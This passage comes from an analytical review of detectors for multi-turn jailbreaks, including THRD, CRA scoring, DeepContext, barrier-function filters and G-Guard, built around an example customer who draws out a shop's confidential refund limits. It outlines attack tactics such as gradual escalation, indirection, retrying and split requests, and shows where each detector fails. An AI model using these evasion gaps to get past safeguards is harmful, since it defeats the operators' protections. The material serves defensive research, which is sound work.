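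The attacks are much less realistic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get past safety training. The sentences came from four of the detector's own phrase categories. Of the assembled attacks, 179 repeat one category, 300 combine several and 100 become more suspicious after a harmless opening. The test therefore shows that the formula can add up phrases of the kind its patterns look for, but it provides little evidence about attackers who choose other words.

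Corll says that the final figures come from a fifth of the data that was not used to choose the formula's settings. But the datasets described in the paper add up to exactly the 10,654 conversations in the final results, and the chart used to choose the factor of 0.45 shows the same totals. Corll seems to have used the same conversations to choose the settings and to test them, which would make the results somewhat too favourable.

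Corll's explanation of the 54 missed attacks is only partly consistent. Corll says 39 of them used a single category with a weight of 0.3 and didn't match it on every turn. This fits the scoring, since a match on every turn would score 0.75 and three matches in four turns would score 0.64. But the paper also describes its single-category attacks as persistent, so the patterns must have failed to recognise some of the sentences that Corll had assigned to them.

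Another passage contradicts this account. Recall jumps from 77.4% to 89.8%, a gain of about 73 attacks, when the factor for the match ratio rises from 0.375 to 0.40. Corll attributes this to all the single-category attacks with a weight of 0.3 crossing the threshold together. But 39 of those attacks are still missed at 0.45, so they can't all have crossed at 0.40. The jump can include only the attacks that matched on every turn. The other 15 misses had harmless opening messages that lowered the match ratio, so they are cases of dilution.

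Corll left the most important result out of the main figures. Recall was 0% on SafeMTData, a set of gradual attacks in innocuous language, and on a set of social engineering conversations. The weighted average did no better. Nothing in these conversations matched a suspicious phrase, so every turn scored 0 and there was nothing to add up. Corll reasonably considers such attacks out of scope for a proxy that only matches phrases, but accumulated scoring is supposed to catch attacks of this kind.

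The refund customer would also score 0 on every turn. If the guard model's invented scores replaced the phrase matches, the same formula would give 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 and block the fifth message. But it would also count every ordinary message scored at 0.10 as a match, so a harmless conversation would start from 0.55 instead of 0.

### THRD: combining the message, the history and the replies

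Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge meaning in *THRD*, a defence that needs no training. It has four components:

- The turn-level risk assessor rates the current message from 1 to 5.
- The historical context analyser reads the conversation and decides whether its overall intent is safe or unsafe. It looks for role-play set-ups, topics that become more sensitive, and earlier turns that together prepare a harmful request.
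- The response evaluator decides whether a reply may help the user towards something harmful, even if the reply itself breaks no rule. It runs only in some circumstances, such as when the current message has a medium risk rating or the conversation is at a late stage.
- The decision module combines these results into a score and chooses how to respond.

Let R be the rating of the current message. Let H and A be the results for the history and the last reply, each equal to a fixed positive number if the result was bad and 0 otherwise. The score is

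F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βA²)

where α and β set how much each result counts. The term in brackets falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the latest message looks harmless. This suits the refund example. Suppose the square root comes to 2 because the analyser suspects the conversation and the evaluator has noticed that the last reply listed the size of the refund. A last message with a rating of 1 would then score 3. A more suspicious message, rated 3, would score 3 + 0.5 × 2, or 4.

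The chatbot answers normally at a score of 2 or below, answers under safety constraints above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

The formula takes H and A from the previous turn, and the software doesn't add up their earlier values. It adds a penalty when the scores rise over three turns in a row, but the published condition also counts equal scores as a rise so, taken literally, it penalises three harmless messages that each score 1. Most of the accumulation happens in the historical context analyser, which re-reads the conversation at each turn.

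This makes THRD slow. Running each kind of check once took about 15 seconds per turn with one test model and 22 seconds with the other, on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The history analysis accounted for 9.6 and 17.2 seconds of those totals.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated attacks. X-Teaming uses several cooperating language models to plan and revise a conversation, and Tempest explores many possible conversations at once. They compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences that evaluate each turn separately. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

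| Defence | X-Teaming, Qwen | X-Teaming, Llama | Tempest, Qwen | Tempest, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Against Tempest, the single-turn defences work almost as well as THRD. THRD's main advantage is against X-Teaming, and all its components contribute to that advantage. With Llama, X-Teaming's success rate was 1.6% against the full system. Removing the rating of the current message raised it to 25.4%, removing the history analysis to 26.1%, and removing the evaluation of replies to 17.1%. Removing the permanent refusal raised it to 5.2%, because some attackers recovered after being refused.

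The exact formula seems to matter less. The researchers tried seven versions, including one that takes the larger of the two past signals and one that doesn't reduce the weight of the history for risky messages, and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each. When they shuffled the earlier turns, the success rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% with Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% with Llama. But both tests used Tempest, which even PROACT nearly stops, so they don't show whether the formula or the order of turns matters against a harder attack.

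THRD also refused few harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 12.4% with Qwen and 18.8% with Llama, compared with 9.6% and 16.0% without a defence. SAGE refused 99.6% with Llama. But these requests came from XSTest, a set of single prompts, so they couldn't trigger the history analysis, the penalty for rising scores or the permanent refusal. If a user's third message triggers a false alarm, THRD refuses the rest of the conversation, and the evaluation doesn't show how often this would happen.

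X-Teaming's conversations had at most seven turns. THRD first refused most of them at turn two and had stopped nearly all of them by turn three. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may be harder to detect if they are spread over much longer conversations or designed around THRD's prompts and scoring.

### The Conversational Risk Accumulation score

Mishra and Naik (2026) proposed a more elaborate sum in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a preprint from April 2026. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation score, or CRA score, combines three signals that describe the conversation as a whole:

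CRA = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × refusal trend

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. Disclosure measures how much sensitive information the replies have revealed about particular people, organisations or places, and it rises faster as a profile nears completion. The refusal trend measures whether the chatbot has been refusing less often, normally over the last six turns. The system issues a warning at 0.45.

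The preprint didn't test the score on any conversations. Its charts show signals that Mishra and Naik simulated over 30 turns to follow the patterns they expected. That is why the simulated attacks score higher than the simulated harmless conversation. The charts illustrate the design but are not evidence that it works.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested a slightly revised score in a July paper with the same title. They generated 600 attacks and 600 harmless conversations on matching topics, each with eight user messages, and held back 240 of the 1,200 for the final test. The AUC was 0.598, only a little better than guessing. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of the attacks, the score flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

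This poor average combines very different results for different types of attack. The score worked almost perfectly on attacks that split a harmful task into parts (an AUC of 0.985) and on those that wore down the chatbot's refusals (1.000). Its AUC was 0.159 on attempts to assemble a profile of someone from scattered facts, so it usually ranked the harmless conversations as more dangerous. Many of the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The disclosure signal relies on software that recognises names, and the software found more names in those conversations than in the attacks, which had fictional targets.

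The score did even worse on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. Its AUC was 0.063, meaning that an ordinary chat nearly always scored higher than an attack. On a larger generated test with five types of attack, adjusting the weights raised the AUC from 0.523 to 0.784. The best combination gave the refusal trend 95% of the weight and drift none.

The transcripts contained enough information to do much better. Given the full text of the 240 test conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly (AUC 1.000). Mishra and colleagues now recommend a small neural network that learns how to combine the signals across turns, and use the fixed sum only to help explain which signals produced a score.

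## Does the path of a conversation carry a signal of its own?

No scoring rule could separate the patient attacker from an honest customer, because their messages had the same scores. A detector that follows the trajectory also records what each message is about, then checks where the conversation is heading and how quickly. If attackers' conversations move differently from honest users', the detector could raise an alarm even though no single message is toxic.

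Software measures how a conversation moves by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar messages close together, like coordinates on a map. The path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages, and the displacement is the distance from the first message to the last. Displacement divided by path length measures how direct the path is, from 0 for a conversation that ends where it began to 1 for a straight line.

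In the refund example, the first four messages would move steadily from refunds in general towards the approval rules, and the fifth would break the pattern. An honest customer might follow much the same path, so it isn't obvious that a conversation's direction reveals intent.

### DeepContext: a memory that learns what to keep

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector from the company Highflame that uses a neural network in place of a hand-set sum. An encoder converts each user message into 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then updates a stored state of 2,048 numbers, so the detector never has to re-read the earlier text. Each number in the state changes according to the same rule:

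new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The network uses the new message and the old state to calculate both the candidate and z, which lies between 0 and 1. If z is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value. In the decaying sum, the developer fixed that share at 80% for every turn, whereas DeepContext learns when to keep or discard old values, separately for each number in the state.

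A classifier then receives the state and the numbers for the latest message, and outputs the probability that the conversation is harmful. Receiving those numbers separately helps it catch a blatant request immediately. But the encoder reads only the user's messages, so the state can't include the list that the refund customer's last message refers to.

The company trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, from public and private collections. It multiplied each example's error by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, so that hard examples counted for more. An easy example with p = 0.9 counts for 1% of its normal weight, and an uncertain one with p = 0.5 counts for 25%. The company made only one pass through the data, to keep the network from memorising the wording of known attacks.

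In a test with 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, for an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next best detectors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. This works out to a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, so precision would fall to about 19% if attacks made up 1% of traffic. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4.

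The average alarm came at turn 4.24. We can't easily tell whether that is early enough without knowing when each chatbot complied. The average can also mislead. Qwen3Guard raised its alarms at turn 3.12 on average, but it caught only 36% of the attacks, probably the most obvious ones.

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the result to the stored state. They found that three of four language models used as judges did worse with the whole conversation than with only its last five turns, and the fourth did no better. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.42 on the full conversation and 0.51 on the last five turns, which is consistent with dilution.

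But DeepContext also came first on JailbreakBench, where every example is a single prompt with no history, scoring an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. Some of its advantage must therefore come from the encoder or the training data. Running DeepContext without its stored state would show how much the memory adds, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The multi-turn attacks were also longer than the benign conversations, with a median of seven turns against four. This may have raised DeepContext's score, because a recurrent network can learn to count turns and a short conversation offers fewer opportunities for a false alarm.

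### The neural barrier function: staying out of an unsafe region

A car can still be on the road but going too fast to stop before a cliff. Engineers who design control systems therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the system can always stay safe. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots. A harmless reply can still leave the chatbot one plausible question away from a harmful reply. The refund conversation is in this position after the assistant's list at turn four.

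Their system represents the conversation as a state x, which starts at zero. At turn k, one network, f, updates the state from the embedding u of the user's message. Another, g, predicts the embedding z of the chatbot's reply:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)  and  zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

Training adjusts both networks until the predicted replies resemble the real ones, so the state ends up storing whatever helps predict the next reply. Once trained, the system needs only the user's messages. All the training replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so f and g model how that chatbot responds, even if the filter protects a different one.

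A third network estimates how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, would rate the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. Its output is

h = P(5) − the largest of P(1), P(2), P(3) and P(4)

The filter blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. If the probability of a 5 is 0.30 and the most likely safe rating has a probability of 0.31, h is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01. The filter would pass this message with a margin of 0.001 but block it with a margin of 0.02.

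The barrier function is the highest value of h + η over all plausible next messages. The unsafe region is the set of states where this value is zero or more. The paper proves that a conversation stays safe if it keeps out of this region, but the proof assumes the networks' predictions are correct. In practice nobody can list every plausible next message, so the filter checks only the one the user sends. This makes it a classifier with memory, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will keep a conversation safe.

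The researchers trained the filter on 5,327 conversations from four automated attacks. The attack had succeeded in 2,254 of them. They tested the filter against the Crescendo, ActorAttack and Opposite-day attacks. ActorAttack approaches a forbidden subject through related people and things, and Opposite-day relies on reversing a harmless request. The table shows the attacks' success rates without and with the filter, and how often the systems refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

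| Chatbot | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter hurts performance on ordinary questions much more than the last column suggests. The GPT-4o results use a margin of 0.001, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 87.0% to 62.7%. Blocked questions counted as wrong answers, so the filter must have blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would have got right. With no margin, the score was 85.1%, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time and Opposite-day 64.5%.

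Hu, Robey and Liu recommend a margin of 0.0005 as a compromise. Their results for Llama 3 8B suggest that this would still block between 9% and 15% of the exam questions the model could answer. Tiny changes in the margin matter because many messages score very close to zero. In one attack described in the paper, the values of h for six successive messages were −0.557, −0.623, −0.001, −0.001, −0.217 and 0.0002. The score did not approach the boundary steadily, but jumped towards it at the third message, moved away at the fifth and crossed it at the sixth.

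The filter works on some unfamiliar attacks. A version trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day cut their success rates against Llama 3 8B from 42.5% to 17.5% and from 40.5% to 15.0%, respectively. A test with an adaptive attacker is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack tried three versions of each message and sent the one that the filter rated most dangerous, whereas someone trying to evade the filter would send the one rated least dangerous. In an independent comparison, Miah and colleagues tested the filter and five other defences against *TRACE*, and on average the filter did no better than STAIR, the strongest of the six.

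Like DeepContext, the filter can work without a path. A version of it was also effective against multi-turn attacks that had been condensed into single messages, cutting their success rate against GPT-4o from 71.3% to 15.4% on one collection and from 76.7% to 20.1% on another. A single message has no path, so the filter must have been responding to the content.

### PsychoPass: what remains after removing length

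Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tested the premise more directly, using classifiers that received only measurements of the path to predict whether a Crescendo attack would succeed. They ran 7,525 of these attacks, each with at most eight turns, against four models, and an automated judge rated 69.6% as successful. They converted the messages into coordinates in two ways, one based on the words used and the other on meaning. They then measured properties of the resulting paths, such as length, directness, speed and the timing of unusual values.

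Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results show whether the path separates successful attacks from failed ones, but not whether it separates attackers from honest users.

In the first experiment, the classifiers reached a near-perfect AUC of 0.991, but they were mostly telling long conversations from short ones. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because path length grows with every turn and served as a substitute.

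In the second experiment, Ozmen and Majumdar removed this clue by keeping only the 2,926 conversations that had lasted at least six turns and cutting each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the type of coordinates and classifier. The best combination identified 68.2% of the successful attacks with a precision of 32.3%. Since 21.9% of these conversations were successful attacks, it must also have flagged about 40% of the failed ones.

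They use the formula AUC = Φ(d/√2) to estimate how much of the original signal came from length, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the gap between the average successful and the average failed attack, in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of 3.35, and 0.70 to a d of 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared contributions add. Shape then accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, of the signal, and length for the other 95%.

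The remaining signal is hard to interpret. With word-based coordinates, the most useful features were the longest stretch in which a coordinate never rose and the timing of unusually low values. With meaning-based coordinates, path length mattered most, even though every conversation now had six turns. No type of feature was reliably useful in all four combinations. Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the long stretches as a chatbot gradually conceding, but the stretches could also reflect something simpler, such as the vocabulary of refusals, which is presumably more common in failed attacks.

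The third experiment tested how early the signal appears by removing turns from the end of the conversations. The AUC fell from 0.70 with six turns to 0.65 with four and 0.61 with two. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 with six turns and 0.49 with four. These scores show only that Llama Guard can't predict which attacks will succeed, a task it wasn't built for, though the paper presents them as a failure of content filters. A guard model that correctly gave all these attacks the same high score would have an AUC of 0.5.

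The early-warning test also excluded nearly nine in ten successful attacks, because only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 lasted six turns or more. For attacks that succeeded at exactly turn six, the full six-turn text already contained the harmful reply. The conversations came from a single attack method, so other kinds of attack may produce a different signal or none.

### Do attacks build up, or do attackers just keep trying?

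The idea of a dangerous path assumes that earlier turns make later ones riskier. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that seems to fit this assumption. Its full collection contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in English and Chinese. The study tested 19 models, including ChatGPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-72B rated each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the model recognised a risk, handled it and remained consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings agreed with human experts' ratings more than 80% of the time on a sample of 100 dialogues.

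*SafeDialBench* tracks the models' scores turn by turn for attacks based on false arguments, one of its seven attack types. The scores fluctuated during the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth, especially for ethics and aggression. The conversation history may weaken the models' resistance, but the later messages may also be harder to answer safely, because annotators wrote the dialogues to lead towards a harmful request. GPT-4 and two Chinese chatbots generated the earlier replies in advance, so the tested models weren't continuing from their own answers.

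*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the multi-turn drop in safety to the combination of longer dialogues and escalating attacks. *SafeDialBench* contains some evidence against a simple build-up. Cao and colleagues examined four strong models more closely and found that gradually changing the subject from harmless to harmful, the tactic that most resembles a steady path, had very little effect. False arguments, reversals and role-play worked better.

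Another explanation is that multi-turn attacks succeed largely because they give the attacker more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 15%, the chance that at least one of eight attempts works is 73%, even if the conversation has no cumulative effect. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one attack may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

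The *PsychoPass* figures imply that an attack still in progress had about a 17% chance of succeeding at each of the first five turns and about 8% at each of the last three. If pressure built up steadily, the chance should rise. However, the easiest requests and the weakest models drop out first, which would lower the later figure even if the history did help the attacker. The decline is therefore compatible with retrying but doesn't prove it.

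Retrying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each and found that the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, although a different system had written the single-turn prompts. Russinovich and Salem's experiment with the swear word is a cleaner comparison, because it kept the request the same and only added the harmless question before it. Context can matter a great deal, at least for some requests.

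If retrying accounts for much of the success, a detector should look for the same request repeated in different words, particularly after a refusal. The path would then stay close to one target over many turns, and a detector tuned to steady drift could miss it. The number of attempts would matter more than their order. Mishra and colleagues' best weighting, which relied almost entirely on the refusal trend, is consistent with this.

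Such a detector would need information that the systems in this section lack. DeepContext and the barrier function read only the user's messages, so they can't detect whether the chatbot has refused. In *PsychoPass*, the attacking software could delete a refused exchange and try again up to twice, but the recorded conversations include only the final path. If a chatbot lets users edit or regenerate messages, a detector will also miss the abandoned versions unless the service keeps them and passes them to it.

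## How can a detector spot a request that draws its meaning from earlier turns?

The aim of indirection detection is to catch messages like the refund customer's fifth, which asked the assistant to expand on "your second point".

### What counts as indirection

People rarely repeat themselves in full when they ask a follow-up question. Brabant, Lecorvé and Rojas-Barahona (2022), in *CoQAR*, distinguish two ways a question can depend on earlier turns. In coreference, a word or phrase stands for something already mentioned, such as "it" or "your second point". In ellipsis, the speaker leaves out words the listener can fill in, as in "And for larger orders?"

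A message that does either is context-dependent, which is normal. Let m be the latest message, c the conversation before it, and r(m, c) the same request rewritten so that someone who hasn't read c could understand it. A context-dependent message m is indirection if r(m, c) is forbidden but m on its own is not, so that the missing meaning is what makes the request harmful.

Indirection, coded wording and gradual escalation differ in what a stranger would understand from the last message alone. With indirection, the stranger can't tell what the user wants. With coded wording, where the user replaces a dangerous word with a harmless one, the stranger misunderstands what the user wants. With gradual escalation, the stranger understands the request but can't see how far the conversation has moved. The refund customer's first three messages are gradual escalation and the fifth is indirection.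 The tactics can overlap, for instance if a user sets up a code in one turn and relies on it three turns later.

NeuralTrust described indirection as "leveraging past context implicitly rather than explicitly", but its own example doesn't quite fit that description. The example, a request to elaborate on a second point, refers openly to the earlier text and leaves only the harm unstated.

No published detector seems to target indirection in this sense by name. *TRACE* comes closest in its vocabulary. Miah and colleagues say one group of its manipulation signs targets "indirection and persistence", but those signs are fictional framing, presenting a harmful request as routine, exploiting refusals, and hiding intent in ciphers. Most of these disguise a request and don't depend on a reference to earlier text. NeuralTrust seems to have put its effort elsewhere. Its co-founder said in the company's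 press release that the defences it was developing were context-aware auditing and "semantic drift detection". The evidence on indirection therefore comes from systems built for related problems.

### Rewriting the message so that it stands alone

The most direct method has three steps:

1. A language model receives the latest message and the conversation before it, including the chatbot's replies.
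2. It rewrites the message as a request that makes sense on its own, without answering it.
3. A single-prompt filter classifies the rewritten request.

In the refund example, the rewritten message might be "Explain how the size of a refund affects whether it goes through at once." A filter with access to the shop's rules could identify this as a question about the refund limits. A general-purpose guard model would probably let it through, since refunds aren't a dangerous subject. Rewriting the message as "Tell me the refund limit" would make it easier to detect, but would require inferring the customer's purpose, and the same inference would be applied to an honest customer.

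Researchers developed question rewriting for question-answering systems, many of which could handle only single questions. *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020) found that rewriting follow-ups to stand alone was an effective way to use these systems in conversations. Single-prompt filters are also limited to one prompt at a time.

Plenty of data exists for training a rewriter. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) describes CANARD, a dataset of more than 40,000 questions rewritten to stand alone. *CoQAR* provides at least two rewrites for each question in about 4,500 conversations. Rewriting ranges from replacing a pronoun with a name to expanding a bare "why?", according to the rules annotators drew up for *On the Robustness of Question Rewriting Systems to Questions of Varying Hardness* (2023).

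CANARD and *CoQAR* build on conversations between people, who rarely give each other long answers with numbered points. Their standard for a good rewrite may also be too loose for safety work. In *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (2020), annotators accepted a rewrite if it captured the context and made sense on its own. Earlier studies typically used BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a rewrite shares with a human's version. A rewrite could score well on BLEU but omit the detail that makes the request harmful.

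In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this method on references between turns. They had GPT-4 expand each of 1,400 harmful prompts into a three-turn dialogue whose last question refers back to something mentioned earlier. Among five small open models, the share of harmful replies rose for three and fell for two. Llama 2's share rose from 14.5% with the original prompts to 39.4% with the dialogues, while Llama 3's fell from 34.9% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the longer context sometimes helped a model detect the danger.

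They then tried two kinds of instruction on two of the models. One told the model to find the references, rewrite the question and then answer it. The other told it only to answer safely.

| Instruction | Harmful replies, ChatGLM3 | Harmful replies, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Find references, rewrite, answer | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Answer safely | 9.1% | 10.4% |

Rewriting helped less than the plain safety instruction, and GPT-4 rated the replies less helpful with either one. But this is a weak test of the three-step method, because a small model did all the work and no separate filter judged the rewritten question.

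In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested a system that judges a rewritten version of the request, but they did not test it on conversations. GPT-4o converts the user's input into a plain English instruction, then tries to answer that instruction, so its own safety training acts as the filter. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, GPT-4o answers the original input.

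The test used harmful instructions divided among several images. Rewriting cut the attacks' success rate from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, an established toolkit from Nvidia, let 7% of the attacks succeed but refused 42% of the harmless requests. The result is encouraging because the harm was spread over several pieces, as it is in a multi-turn attack. But all the pieces arrived together, so the rewriter only had to assemble them, not search a long conversation for the meaning of a phrase like "your second point".

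The same study supports the idea behind rewriting, that a model may refuse a request in one format and accept it in another. Broomfield and colleagues sent enciphered requests to eight models, either in one message or split over several. The average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the requests that succeeded often differed. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% worked only in one message.

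### Scoring the message with and without its context

A detector could skip the rewriting and have a guard model score the message twice, once alone and once after the rest of the conversation. The difference shows how much risk the context adds:

d = s(m | c) − s(m)

When a message scores higher in context than alone, it may be getting its harmful meaning from earlier turns, or the guard model may only be reacting to those turns. Suppose the refund customer's last message scores 0.02 alone and 0.45 in context, so d is 0.43. If "Thanks" in its place would have scored 0.01 alone and 0.40 in context, subtracting that rise of 0.39 from d leaves only 0.04 for the message itself. A detector that compares scores needs a neutral message like this as a control, which means running the guard model more often.

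No published jailbreak detector seems to use this comparison as its main signal. Studies of online comments give some evidence of how often it would matter. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), judging nine toxic only with context and four only without it. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement, because different people judged the two versions.

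*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that context mainly had the opposite effect, making comments that seemed toxic alone look harmless. A useful detector must therefore use context to clear messages as well as to flag them.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers on 20,000 comments and found no consistent benefit from including the previous comment. Including it raised the AUC of Perspective, a toxicity classifier already trained on millions of comments, from 0.79 to 0.82, but the increase was not statistically significant. They attribute the result to how rarely a comment's toxicity depends on context. A classifier that ignores context gets nearly all the other comments right, so training does little to teach it to use context. The same problem might help explain why Llama Guard 3 gained so little from the conversation history.

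Even people find it hard to use a lot of context. In early trials, annotators who received more of the preceding discussion tended to ignore it completely. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore showed only one previous comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the comment under review.

Some of the same researchers later proposed predicting which comments need context. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) calls this "context sensitivity estimation" and suggests using it to tell moderators when to look at the previous post. A chatbot company could similarly run a check that takes little compute on every message, and reserve the more compute-intensive audit for messages whose meaning depends on the conversation.

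However, comments on a discussion page are only a rough guide to chatbot conversations. The annotators were looking for rude or disrespectful language, which is often visible in the comment itself, whereas the subject of a request to expand on a second point is unclear without the earlier turns.

### Tracing which earlier passage drives the reply

A detector can also start from the chatbot's draft reply and work backwards. It removes one earlier passage at a time and measures how much less likely the same reply becomes. For a passage X and a reply Y, the influence of X is

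Δ(X) = log P(Y | full conversation) − log P(Y | conversation without X)

Dividing by the number of tokens in the reply makes long and short replies comparable. Suppose the assistant's draft has 20 tokens, and removing the list from turn four lowers its log-probability from −12 to −52. The influence is 40, or 2 per token, so the list made each token about 7.4 times as likely on average (e² ≈ 7.4). Removing the customer's first question might barely change the log-probability.

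*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to protect AI agents from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. When an agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message, the system compares how much the user's request and each piece of outside text influenced that choice. If a piece of outside text had more influence than the request, allowing for an adjustable margin, another model removes any hidden instructions from it. The system also deletes the agent's subsequent reasoning before the agent decides again. A fairly small model calculates the influences in one batch, which limits the delay. On two benchmarks, attacks almost never succeeded, and the agents remained almost as fast and useful as without a defence.

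Kim, Parmar and colleagues can treat strong influence from outside text as suspicious because in their setting the user is honest and the attacker is somebody else, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The answer to any follow-up question should also depend heavily on earlier text, so a high Δ doesn't indicate an attack.

Attribution can still help find the passage that a message depends on, so that a filter can read the two together. In the refund example, it would also show that the draft depends heavily on the refund limits in the system prompt. That dependence is much stronger evidence than a reference to a list, because the shop has said these limits are confidential. However, if the model had learned the forbidden material in training, there would be no passage to remove.

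Removing one passage at a time can also miss repeated information. If the assistant had given the same list twice, removing either copy would barely affect the reply, so both would appear unimportant.

### Linking entities across turns

A graph can connect messages that mention the same people, places or things. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called G-Guard that uses such a graph. A language model extracts the entities in each user message and the relationships between them. G-Guard adds a node for the message, links it to those entities, and merges the result with the graph of earlier messages. Two messages about the same company are then connected through the company's node, even if only the first is suspicious. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from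 its neighbours, then classifies the latest message as harmful or not.

G-Guard also uses a database of short questions, each labelled harmful or benign. It takes a weighted average of the embeddings of the user's messages, finds the most similar question in the database, and adds that question and its label to the graph.

Without the labelled question, G-Guard's graph was little better than guessing on conversations derived from JailbreakBench. Recall fell from 79% to 71%, and precision from 75% to 52%. About half of these test questions were harmful, so the false-positive rate works out at roughly 26% with the labelled question and 66% without it.

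Even the better result may overstate G-Guard's performance, because the database draws on the same collections of questions as the tests. G-Guard could sometimes retrieve the exact question from which an attack was made. It also had perfect scores on HarmBench, but accuracy equals recall for every system on that test, which suggests that it contained only harmful questions and so provides no evidence about false alarms.

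All the attacks came from ActorAttack, which relies on related people and things, so a graph of entities suits it. The refund customer's last message is harder to handle because G-Guard reads only user messages, and "your second point" names nothing the customer had mentioned. Adding the assistant's replies would put the size of the refund into the graph, but G-Guard would still have to work out which item was the second.

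### Why a reference is weak evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of attacking follow-ups depend on earlier text, compared with 60% of benign ones. Detecting this dependence multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. If 1% of follow-ups are attacks, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1.5:99, and the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

Real conversations suggest that 60% is about right for benign users. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify messages from 350 real conversations, after removing the toxic ones. Of the user messages, 36.4% were self-contained and the other 63.6% depended on earlier turns. With that figure, the multiplier couldn't exceed 1 ÷ 0.636, or about 1.57, even if every attacking message referred back. One user in their data asked a chatbot to add references to a text, then complained,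 "The second one is not working," which is structured much like the refund customer's last message.

Counting references over several turns doesn't help much either, because people who write short follow-ups tend to keep doing so, which makes the later messages much less informative than the first. Five context-dependent messages would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, only if each were independent evidence.

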